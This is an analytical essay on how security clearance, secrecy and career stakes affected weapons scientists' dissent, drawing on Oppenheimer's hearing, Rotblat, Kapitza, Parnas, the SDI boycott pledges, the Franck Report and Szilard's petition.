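Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb was not the formal ground for the final decision. The Atomic Energy Commission defined the issue as whether national security warranted his continued access to restricted data. Thomas Murray, who voted against him, wrote in his opinion that the government can command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, stressed in his dissent that "powerful personal enemies" had helped to build the case. Oppenheimer had told conflicting stories about the 1943 approach and admitted lying about it, so he did not lose his clearance only for opposing a weapon. But the officials who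 accused him did treat his advice as a reason for suspicion, and the Commission published the transcript, so other scientists could read how four-year-old policy advice had ended up in a security case.

Oppenheimer depended little on his clearance for his living. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and the decision to revoke his clearance came one day before his government consulting contract expired. A young weapons designer who lost his clearance would have lost his livelihood. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer because the process had been flawed.

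Oppenheimer's security hearing immediately prompted many other scientists to speak out. Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and other leading physicists testified for him, and hundreds of staff members at Los Alamos signed a protest after the board's finding. Many colleagues shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Bethe continued to advise the government for years. These reactions suggest that the hearing did not frighten the whole profession into silence.

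However, most of the physicists who testified were famous and had university posts, and a junior designer who kept a doubt to himself would have left no record. The hearing also gave advisers a reason to keep to technical questions, since the board had treated an adviser's influence on other matters as suspect. The hearing plausibly discouraged people from speaking, but the protests of 1954 cannot show how much.

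### What investigations did to bystanders

Some evidence on ordinary staff comes from just before the hearing. *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952) draws on long interviews with 70 professional employees of more than a dozen federal agencies in Washington, and with 15 university teachers, about how the loyalty and security programs of the time affected the people under them. In a security case, an agency could suspend an employee without telling him the specific charges, and he had no appeal outside the agency.

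Each interview began with a story about a colleague of undoubted loyalty who has learned that a neighbor he is friendly with is accused of being a communist. The colleague fears that he is under suspicion himself. He also has a reasonably attractive job offer outside the government, which he would normally turn down. The interviewer asked whether he should take the job, talk to the loyalty board or security officers at once, or wait and do nothing. In later questions, he received a letter of inquiry and then a formal charge with suspension from work.

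Opinions differed. One man would have stayed and fought on principle. Another advised going to the security officers immediately because it would look good. A third wanted to advise staying but thought it might be best to leave "quickly and quietly", because nobody would question the loyalty of a man who had resigned before being accused. The model predicts this kind of quiet exit for someone with a decent outside offer when speaking becomes dangerous.

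The more troubling answers described a loss of horizontal voice in everyday talk. Some respondents said federal employees should avoid discussing atomic energy, religion and equal rights for Black Americans. One man took an earlier bus to work because he had overheard regular passengers on his usual bus discussing politics. Another remembered that a year or two earlier, people in his office had argued every side of whether to admit communist China to the United Nations. He said he would not believe his ears if anyone argued for admission now.

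Full investigations cleared about 60 people for every one they did not, according to an official figure that Jahoda and Cook cite. But the process itself was punishing. Respondents described colleagues who fell ill, paid several hundred dollars for a lawyer or found that coworkers still distrusted them after the board had cleared them. Even an employee who expected to be cleared could therefore decide that it was better never to attract attention.

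Seeing a colleague investigated seemed to affect employees a great deal. Those who had watched an innocent colleague suffer were often more cautious afterwards, while those who had seen someone fight calmly and win took courage from it. The university teachers were encouraged by colleagues at the University of California who had refused to sign a loyalty oath. Support from superiors also made a large difference, and one man would have advised a colleague to fight in his own department but to run anywhere else. Jahoda and Cook noticed that critics of the programs could spread fear by accident, because listeners learned what to avoid from every indignant story about an absurd charge. The protests over Oppenheimer may have both encouraged and frightened people, since they showed solidarity but also publicized the penalty.

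The study can't establish how common any of this was. Jahoda and Cook interviewed willing people they could reach through personal introductions. They called the work exploratory and warned that the group did not represent federal employees. They had no comparison group and no interviews from before the programs began. Two people refused to take part because they doubted it was proper for someone in their position, so the study may have missed the most cautious people. The fears concerned friends, reading and political opinions, and few respondents can have worked on anything like a bomb. The interviews make it plausible that clearance rules can suppress talk among colleagues, but they do not show that weapons scientists held back objections to their weapons.

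### The lawful channels

A cleared employee who sees something wrong can legally report it to his superiors, to an inspector general (an official who investigates agency misconduct) and in some cases to Congress, whose members can hear secrets that it would be illegal to tell a newspaper. If these channels work, secrecy law only restricts whom an objector can tell.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created one such channel for staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies. An employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions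 on how to contact them securely.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The term covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An analyst can use the procedure to report that her agency lied to Congress about a program, but not to argue that a lawful program is unwise. The act does not cover most bomb designers, because they do not work in intelligence. Staff of the companies and universities that run the weapons laboratories have separate protections, mainly for reporting danger, waste and lawbreaking, but these also give them no forum for disputing a weapon's purpose.

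Another weakness is that the agency head can delay a complaint. In 2019 an intelligence officer used the procedure to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible. The acting director of national intelligence held it past the deadline, on Justice Department advice that it did not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Congress received it in late September, after the delay had become a public controversy. An employee with a less newsworthy concern could not count on the same public pressure.

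Despite its name, the 1998 act did not forbid retaliation. A 2012 directive from President Obama barred officials from using a clearance decision to punish a lawful disclosure, and Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. An employee who suspects reprisal appeals within the agency first and can then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case. The law requires reviewers to give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. The Supreme Court had noted in *Egan* that Congress could provide for outside review of clearance decisions, but Congress did not open them to the courts and left the executive branch to enforce the ban.

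By 2026 that enforcement was under strain. Curlee reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board received more than 20,000 appeals in fiscal 2025, four times its usual number. The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, lost its leader and dropped the cases of more than 2,000 dismissed probationary employees. Neither body normally hears complaints from the main intelligence agencies, so these figures reflect the position of civil servants in general more than the state of the 1998 procedure. They are most relevant to cleared scientists in ordinary federal departments, such as those who oversee the weapons laboratories.

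Curlee lost her White House post in April 2025 and now writes from a fellowship for dismissed officials, so she has a stake in the argument. She contrasts the thousands of national security staff who lost their jobs with the handful who have criticized the government under their own names. This contrast does not measure suppressed dissent, because many of the others may have had nothing to reveal or may have wanted to move on. A conversation she overheard at CIA headquarters better illustrates how clearance might discourage speech. An employee who was asked what she would do after the dismissals said she would keep her mouth shut, and added that a defense technology company was hiring. Jobs at such companies often require the same clearance.

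The president has also withdrawn clearances from named individuals, 50 on his first day back in office and 15 more in March 2025. One of the 15 was a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers. He sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore his clearance, which it did the following month. The government has appealed, arguing that courts cannot review a clearance decision, whatever its motive. An employee who wants to report classified wrongdoing may need a lawyer with a clearance, and lawyers who take such clients must now consider the risk to their own clearances.

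## Leaving a weapons program

Scientists can avoid or leave a weapons program in several ways, and other people learn different things from each. Some refuse to join. Lise Meitner, who helped establish that the atom had been split, turned down an invitation to the Manhattan Project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb", according to NTI's *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*. Max Born also kept away from the project, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*, and Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* lists Franco Rasetti, a colleague of Enrico Fermi, alongside Meitner. Refusing usually takes less sacrifice than other kinds of exit, because someone who has never held the job has no clearance or salary to lose. A program can also cope with a refusal easily, since the recruiter can approach somebody else.

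| Kind of exit | What those in charge learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to join | That a candidate is unavailable, and why if he tells them | Usually nothing at the time |
| Moving to other work in the same laboratory | That he prefers another project | Nothing, since he is still on the staff |
| Quiet exit | That he has gone, and the reason if he argued first | Nothing, or a false reason |
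| Public exit | The reason, and that outsiders now know it too | As much of the reason as secrecy law allows |
| Flight abroad | That a foreign government may now have their secrets | Nothing until he or his hosts choose to publish |

Moving to another project lets a scientist keep his income and clearance. *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (Physics Today, 1986) reports that Alex DeVolpi told fellow physicists that year that Argonne was getting more money both for missile defense and for ways of verifying arms control treaties. A physicist there who disliked missile defense could perhaps have asked to work on verification, and nobody outside the laboratory would have noticed. At the other extreme, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain from the Soviet biological weapons program and gave the British government information that he could not have given it by resigning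 lawfully.

### What a scientist gives up

Career dependence lowers *E*, the value of leaving in the game between a physicist and his director. Few laboratories design warheads, so a designer who leaves one usually leaves the field. Much of what he knows has no use elsewhere, and a university's hiring committee isn't allowed to read his secret reports to judge his work.

The longer a scientist works in a weapons program, the more he knows about it and the more he would lose by leaving. The people best able to judge the program may therefore be those with the most to lose by quitting.

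Housing and family can add to what a scientist loses by leaving. A designer at Arzamas-16 lived with his family inside a guarded zone and needed permission to leave it. The state supplied his home as well as his job, so changing jobs would have meant moving his family, and officials could refuse to let him quit. An American director could make resigning difficult but could not forbid it in peacetime. The wartime Los Alamos laboratory was closer to the Soviet arrangement. It was a fenced army post where staff lived in project housing, and even the best-known scientist to leave had to ask permission first.

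### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick. Chadwick later led the British team on the Manhattan Project and brought Rotblat to Los Alamos early in 1944. Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He explained why he left in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

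General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked at a dinner in the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that this was a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day in the war against Germany. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he foresaw. When it became clear toward the end of the year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, Rotblat saw no reason to stay and asked for permission to return to Britain.

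When Chadwick passed on the request, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, Rotblat had arranged to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. With Chadwick's permission, Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project, but the meetings broke a security rule. The agents had included dated conversations that Rotblat could easily show to be invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving.

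Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that Rotblat was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Chadwick had helped him put a box of his research notes and letters on a train in Washington, but it was missing when Rotblat reached New York, and he never got it back. In e-mails shortly before his death, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues his real reason for leaving. The spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

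The cover story prevented the effect that Hirschman saw in East Germany, where people who stayed took other people's departures as a sign that something was wrong. Many scientists at Los Alamos had joined for the same reason as Rotblat. His departure could have made them ask whether that reason still held, but they heard that he had left because he missed his wife. Rotblat concluded from talks before and long after he left that some colleagues had agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. Colleagues cited scientific curiosity more often than fear, and he thought most of them had no moral doubts.

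Rotblat depended less on the project than many of them. He had published more than a dozen papers before the war, and *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) quotes Chadwick's view that he knew more about the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, than anyone then in England. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool to revive the physics department. Rotblat lost more by leaving nuclear physics altogether than by leaving the project. When he applied to teach at a London medical college in 1949, Chadwick warned him that he was close to election to the Royal Society and would never get in if he took the job. The Society elected him in 1995, when he was 86.

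### Was Rotblat the only one?

In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the atomic bomb project on moral grounds. Many accounts of Rotblat's life make the same claim, some more cautiously. One in the *New York Review of Books* qualifies it with "as far as I know".

Rotblat's motives were probably more mixed than the claim implies. He warned at the start of his 1985 essay that he had left out personal matters, though they were not unimportant. His wife really was in occupied Poland, and her last letter had reached him five years before he left. Brown, his biographer, calls his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the essay, though "no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his story. This evidence does not rule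 out conscience as a motive, but Rotblat wrote the essay forty years after the events, and anyone who uses it as evidence should allow for that.

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was no longer likely to get a bomb, but the claim that he was the only one to do so is harder to defend. Officials told him to hide his reason, and his colleagues heard a false one. If another physicist had left under the same instruction, the records might mention a sick parent or a university post, so it may be impossible to establish how many others left for similar reasons. The claim also leaves out the scientists who refused to join.

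### Pyotr Kapitza

Pyotr Kapitza's departure from the Soviet bomb project began with a dispute over who should run it. He had tried to choose where he worked before. He spent thirteen years at Cambridge, keeping his Soviet citizenship and visiting home almost every summer, until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning to England in 1934. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that they may have been reacting to another physicist, George Gamow, who had stayed in the West after a conference the year before. Gamow had been asking for extensions of his leave, partly on Kapitza's advice.

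Unable to leave the Soviet Union, Kapitza thought of giving up physics for physiology. Officials objected strongly, and in practice he could not change fields. They may have objected because they suspected him of trying to avoid work that would help Soviet industry. They built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment for it, but he went two years without doing research.

By 1945 Kapitza ran a government department that produced oxygen for industry by a method he had invented, and he was one of two scientists on the nine-member committee in charge of the bomb. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former chief of secret police, chaired the committee. In October Kapitza complained to Stalin that Beria did not respect scientists, and asked to leave the committee. He wrote again at length in November, repeating his request and comparing Beria to a conductor who ought to "not only wave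 the baton, but also understand the score". Stalin released him in December.

Kapitza's letters do not support some later accounts that treat his resignation as a refusal to build the bomb. He recommended a two-year plan, a search for quicker and cheaper methods, and a rule that administrators' orders would need a scientist's signature. He is unlikely to have advised Stalin on how to get the bomb sooner if he objected to it. Kozhevnikov thinks that the threats to resign may have been rhetoric, and that Kapitza was really asking for more power over the project. If so, Kapitza overestimated how much Stalin needed him, because Igor Kurchatov was already directing the scientific work and Stalin could accept the resignation without losing the bomb.

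Kapitza kept his oxygen department at first. In April 1946 a state commission approved his newest machine with only minor criticisms. The government then ordered a wider review and added three engineers whom Kapitza considered his scientific opponents. The second report was much harsher, and in August he lost both the department and his institute. Because his Moscow home stood on the institute's land, he moved to his country house and continued small experiments there. He lost his last teaching post at Moscow University in January 1950, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. He became director of the institute again in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

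The consequences of leaving the project are hard to separate from those of quarreling with Beria. Kozhevnikov found no document proving that Beria arranged the dismissals, although he thinks it likely. The leadership was also suspicious of physicists more widely. Kurchatov's notes of a meeting with Stalin in January 1946 record misgivings about whom Kapitza and three other leading physicists were really working for.

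Outsiders learned almost nothing from his departure. The official decision blamed him for failings in his oxygen machines. Western colleagues believed he was building the Soviet bomb, while others later reported that he had fallen from favor for refusing to build it. The line about the conductor circulated among Soviet physicists, but the November letter became widely known only in 1989.

### David Parnas

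In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was supposed to shoot the missiles down in flight. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long worked on software for the US Navy, joined a panel advising the program on the computers that would control the battle. On June 28, 1985, he resigned and sent SDI officials eight short essays explaining why the software could never be trustworthy.

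Parnas (1985) argues in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that large programs become reliable through use and repair, because even the best programmers make mistakes that nobody finds until people use the program. Programmers would have to write missile defense software that could tell warheads from decoys without knowing beforehand what either would look like. The software would run on a network that the enemy might partly destroy, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. An attack might last half an hour, leaving no time for repairs. Parnas concluded that the country could never have good reason to trust such a system, even if it happened to work.

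Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported his reasons for resigning in the New York Times two weeks after he left, along with a reply from the program. Commander James Offutt conceded that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable, but said that the research was meant to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

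Parnas could resign without losing his livelihood. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, and the panel was a side job that paid $1,000 a day. Software engineers also had many possible employers. He had security clearances, but his argument rested on general facts about software, so two journals could print his essays in full. A warhead designer who resigned over a flaw in a warhead would not have had as many other employers or been free to publish the argument. Parnas also stressed that he did not object to weapons in general, which made it harder to dismiss him as a political opponent.

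Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts immediately after leaving and was surprised when he did not, he said in a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*. His fear was reasonable, because in July 1985 Donald Hicks, the nominee for a senior Pentagon research post, told senators that he did not much want to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Parnas took a risk, but he had a university salary to live on if he lost the contracts.

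### The pledges to refuse missile defense money

University scientists made their refusal to join the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) a public protest. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and the American Physical Society has reproduced its text. The signers feared that their participation would lend the program their universities' prestige, and they wanted to persuade the public and Congress to oppose it.

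By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge to refuse Star Wars funding, including majorities in 59 physics departments. In the country's top 20, 57 percent of the faculty had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, later put the total at nearly 7,000. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by October 1985, according to *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Organizers admitted that some signers might lose by turning down the money. But a professor who signed kept his post and could see his colleagues signing too, which eases the problem of everyone waiting for others to act.

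Scientists at government and industrial laboratories who opposed the program wrote to Congress asking it to limit missile defense to exploratory research, but they did not pledge to refuse the money, as other scientists did. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. This is some of the clearest evidence that career dependence affects how people object. Both groups opposed the program in the same months, and the group whose members might have had to give up their jobs chose voice without exit. The groups also differed in other ways, so career dependence may not fully explain why they objected differently.

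The pledge was weak as a threat to withdraw labor, because it did not leave the program short of applicants. A spokesman said the program's university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. The program's chief scientist, James Ionson, added that most of the signers worked in fields it did not need. Both had an interest in playing down the protest, but an organizer of the pledge, Lisbeth Gronlund, also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

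The boycott's value as a message depended on how well its signers represented physicists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, commissioned a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying a missile defense by 62 percent to 23, but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 percent to 21. The signers therefore spoke for most physicists about deployment, but refused money for a kind of research that most physicists supported. Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about the program's goals but argued against the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues.

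### Does leaving only remove the objector?

An official who wants a program to go ahead may be glad to see its critics leave. Los Alamos tested a bomb less than seven months after Rotblat sailed, and he took no part in the arguments about using it on Japan. Parnas had called the battle software for missile defense impossible, but the panel he left took a favorable view of it in Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), which the missile defense office received that February. He might have written a dissent if he had stayed.

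But a dissent inside the panel would have reached few people. After Parnas resigned, his letter and essays reached the White House, where they were kept in a staff file from September 1985 that is now at the Ronald Reagan Library. In December he told a congressional committee that the country could never trust the software, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). Legislators who were not programmers could ask other experts whether he was right, because his argument contained no secrets. The effect of his public dissent is uncertain. Congress had already cut the program's budget request by $400 million the year before he resigned, so later cuts are not clear evidence of his influence.

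Few people who leave government make their reasons public, even outside weapons laboratories. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck counted the resignations of senior US officials and found that only a small minority protested publicly. These officials usually had better prospects outside government than a weapons designer would. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why a weapons scientist leaves quietly, although it can make even a willing protester hard to understand.

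Exit can also make later voice possible. Back in Britain, Rotblat helped found the Atomic Scientists Association and then the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. He could hardly have done this from a weapons laboratory. But he first published his reasons for leaving in 1985, and his colleagues at Los Alamos had needed to hear them in 1944, while they could still decide whether to follow him.

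## Objecting from inside a weapons program

A few months after Rotblat left Los Alamos, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory were arguing with one another, and then with the government, about whether to use the bomb. They used voice without exit, objecting while they stayed in their jobs.

The risks and possible results of voice depend largely on who hears it. A scientist can take her objection to her superiors, which is legal and usually safest, but they may have chosen the plan she objects to. She can tell colleagues, who may share her doubts but can't change the plan alone. A cabinet secretary or a member of Congress may be able to overrule her director, though she may have to go through the director to reach either of them. The public can put pressure on all of them, but telling the public may be a crime.

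### Talking to colleagues first

In *On the Fruitful Convergences of Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell proposed the term "horizontal voice" for talk among people who share a grievance. He drew on research and on his own daily life during the most repressive years of Argentina's last military regime. He argued that several kinds of voice Hirschman described are impossible without horizontal voice. Nobody can organize a petition without first finding out who else might sign, so a government that makes people afraid to talk to their neighbors has less need to forbid petitions.

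Compartmentalization can also limit dissent without frightening anyone. According to Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), many people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were making a bomb, so few at any site knew enough to consider signing a petition about it. General Groves had imposed compartmentalization to protect secrets, and the museum describes its effect on dissent as inadvertent. Those who knew about the bomb could not freely ask colleagues in other sections what they thought.

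But the army had also brought scientists together, and APS points out that the wartime laboratories connected researchers as never before. In Chicago, people had time to talk because the main technical problems were largely solved. The army ordered them to discuss these questions only in twos and threes. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, they got around the order by scheduling small meetings in a room with a large anteroom, where the people waiting held the real discussion.

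Secrecy still delayed them. John Simpson, a young physicist at the laboratory, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as James Franck and Leo Szilard were already exploring the same questions. The two groups eventually began working together. Their superiors may have known even less about the scientists' unease. Byers quotes Groves's record of telling the under secretary of war on March 27, 1945, that he had heard no rumors of anyone "flinching" from using the bomb.

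### The Franck Report

Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, first tried to reach the president through personal contacts. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on April 12 with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard wanted to discuss international control of nuclear energy, but by his account, Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage.

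Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which considered the bomb's use and consulted a panel of four scientists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory. On June 1 the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that Compton reported these conclusions in Chicago, and that Franck and others then set up their own committee. Byers, however, thinks Compton told his staff about the Interim Committee but apparently not what it would advise. If she is right, Franck's group tried to influence a recommendation without knowing the committee had already made it.

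The seven members finished their work on June 11. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued from the country's long-term interests:

- The United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had uranium.
- Having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, since its people and industry were crowded into a few cities that a surprise attack could destroy.
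- Safety therefore required either international control of nuclear weapons or the dispersal of American cities and industry.
- Other countries would not trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning, so an attack on Japan could ruin the chance of an agreement.

The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and American public opinion approved. If international control looked unlikely, the report said it might be better to delay even a demonstration, because revealing the bomb would start an arms race and every year of delay would increase the American lead. The report acknowledged that information might leak during a delay and that secret development could make other countries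 suspicious.

This was the use of voice that Schoppa missed in the game between the physicist and his director. Without threatening to stop work, Franck and his colleagues wanted to change what the government thought was good for the country, and they began by disclaiming any authority on national policy. They accepted that a sudden attack might save American lives, but thought that later losses might outweigh this. Their argument was incomplete because they did not estimate how many people would die if the war went on.

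Compton forwarded the group's report to Stimson the next day with a covering memo, in which he objected that the group had not mentioned the lives that might be lost in a longer war. He added that the world might not accept the sacrifices needed for peace unless it saw the bomb used. Byers believes that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, and she points out that Franck's group had considered both matters. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, writes instead that Compton raised doubts but urged Stimson to study the report.

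Compton also sat on the panel of four scientists that assessed his own staff's advice, and on June 16 the panel disagreed with it. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Atomic Archive, 1945) did recommend telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the project before using the bomb. But the panel could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reproduced in Ptak, 2008). By Compton's account, Lawrence had been reluctant and the others persuaded him.

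The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on June 21. Five days later Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarized the Chicago arguments for him, so the objection did reach the top of the War Department. On June 27 Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, asked for something similar, a warning to Japan before any attack. The scientists' objection may have come too late. Byers cites historians who believe that Truman made his decision on June 1, ten days before Franck's group had finished.

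After the decision, the army went on to censor the Franck Report, as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The censor changed a claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times, and inked out a sentence about the scientists' reluctance to use the weapon.

### Szilard's petition

After the panel's reply, Szilard appealed directly to the president on moral grounds. In an early version of his petition, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. That version gathered 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the notes to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, but he rewrote it to attract more support instead of submitting it. The final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen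 detailed surrender terms and refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

Seventy people signed this version, including Szilard. The only other member of Franck's committee to sign was J. J. Nickson. Some signers were senior, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner and the laboratory's assistant director, Walter Bartky. But twenty were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles, and two were soldiers in the army's technical detachment. These signatures are evidence that people did not have to be famous scientists to risk objecting.

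In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent with copies of the petition for other laboratories, Szilard (1945) wrote that it would matter for scientists to go on record even if they had little chance of influencing events. Hirschman thought people could find this kind of voice worthwhile in itself. Many of Szilard's colleagues blamed Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes. Szilard wrote that those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

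On the same day, Groves sought evidence against Szilard by asking Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, what the two men had discussed in Washington two years earlier (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have accused him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been careful "to the point of brusqueness" and had refused to answer one question because he now worked for the American government. Groves never found grounds for a charge, so Szilard kept his liberty as he had expected, though he had underestimated how far Groves would go.

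The younger signers had less protection. The army later drew up lists that marked each of them as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used these lists for retaliation. This is plausible, but the lists do not prove it. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get clearances and others did not want to. This does not show how many lost a clearance because they had signed.

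At the other laboratories, the petition depended on who was willing to circulate it. Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where scientists had formed an informal association. Howard Gest recalls meetings there about the political implications of atomic energy in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The petition spread quickly until military authorities stopped it, arguing that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. On this reasoning, employees could hardly circulate any petition about a secret weapon, since it would have to mention the weapon.

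Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures for the petition at Los Alamos but decided not to. He later said that Oppenheimer had persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Teller gave this account long after he had testified against Oppenheimer, so he may have had reasons to shift the responsibility. Oppenheimer himself had just advised the government to use the bomb, a similarly political act. The Los Alamos chemist Lilli Hornig heard about the petition and thought it was a good idea, but felt that the military had made its decision long before. Her reaction fits the evidence from ordinary workplaces that people often keep quiet because they expect speaking up to change nothing, even when they are not afraid.

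### The Daniels poll

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, who now directed the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. Daniels (1945) writes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to their group members individually. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels dated the vote to Thursday, July 18, but that day was a Wednesday. Ptak places Compton's request before the first bomb test on July 16, so the vote was probably on Thursday, July 12.

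| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
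| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 19 of the 150 voters chose an option that ruled out military use, so the results do not show that the staff opposed using the bomb. But 124 wanted some kind of demonstration before full use, or instead of it, whereas the Interim Committee planned to attack without warning. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could have meant either a harmless explosion that the Japanese could see or an attack on a military base. Compton could therefore count those votes as support for dropping the bomb on Japan, and Szilard as support for giving Japan another chance to surrender.

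The secret ballot let people object without attracting attention, and many more voted for restraint than signed the petition. Some of those who voted for restraint but did not sign probably disagreed with Szilard's moral argument or had no chance to sign. Still, the poll shows that signatures alone would have understated the unease in Chicago. The poll did little for horizontal voice, because people answered separately and Daniels reported the results to Compton, who could decide who else saw them.

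### Where the petition stopped

Groves had insisted that Szilard use official channels. Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who later brought the charges against Oppenheimer. Nichols passed it to Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August, when the bombs were almost ready to drop. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it.

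Delay could stop the petition without anyone forbidding it. Each person in the chain could take his time without breaking the rules, and Groves, who most wanted to use the bomb, controlled the last step before the secretary's office. Franck's group had got a faster hearing a month earlier because Compton sent their work straight to Stimson. The difference suggests that one unwilling person can keep an objection from getting through an internal channel.

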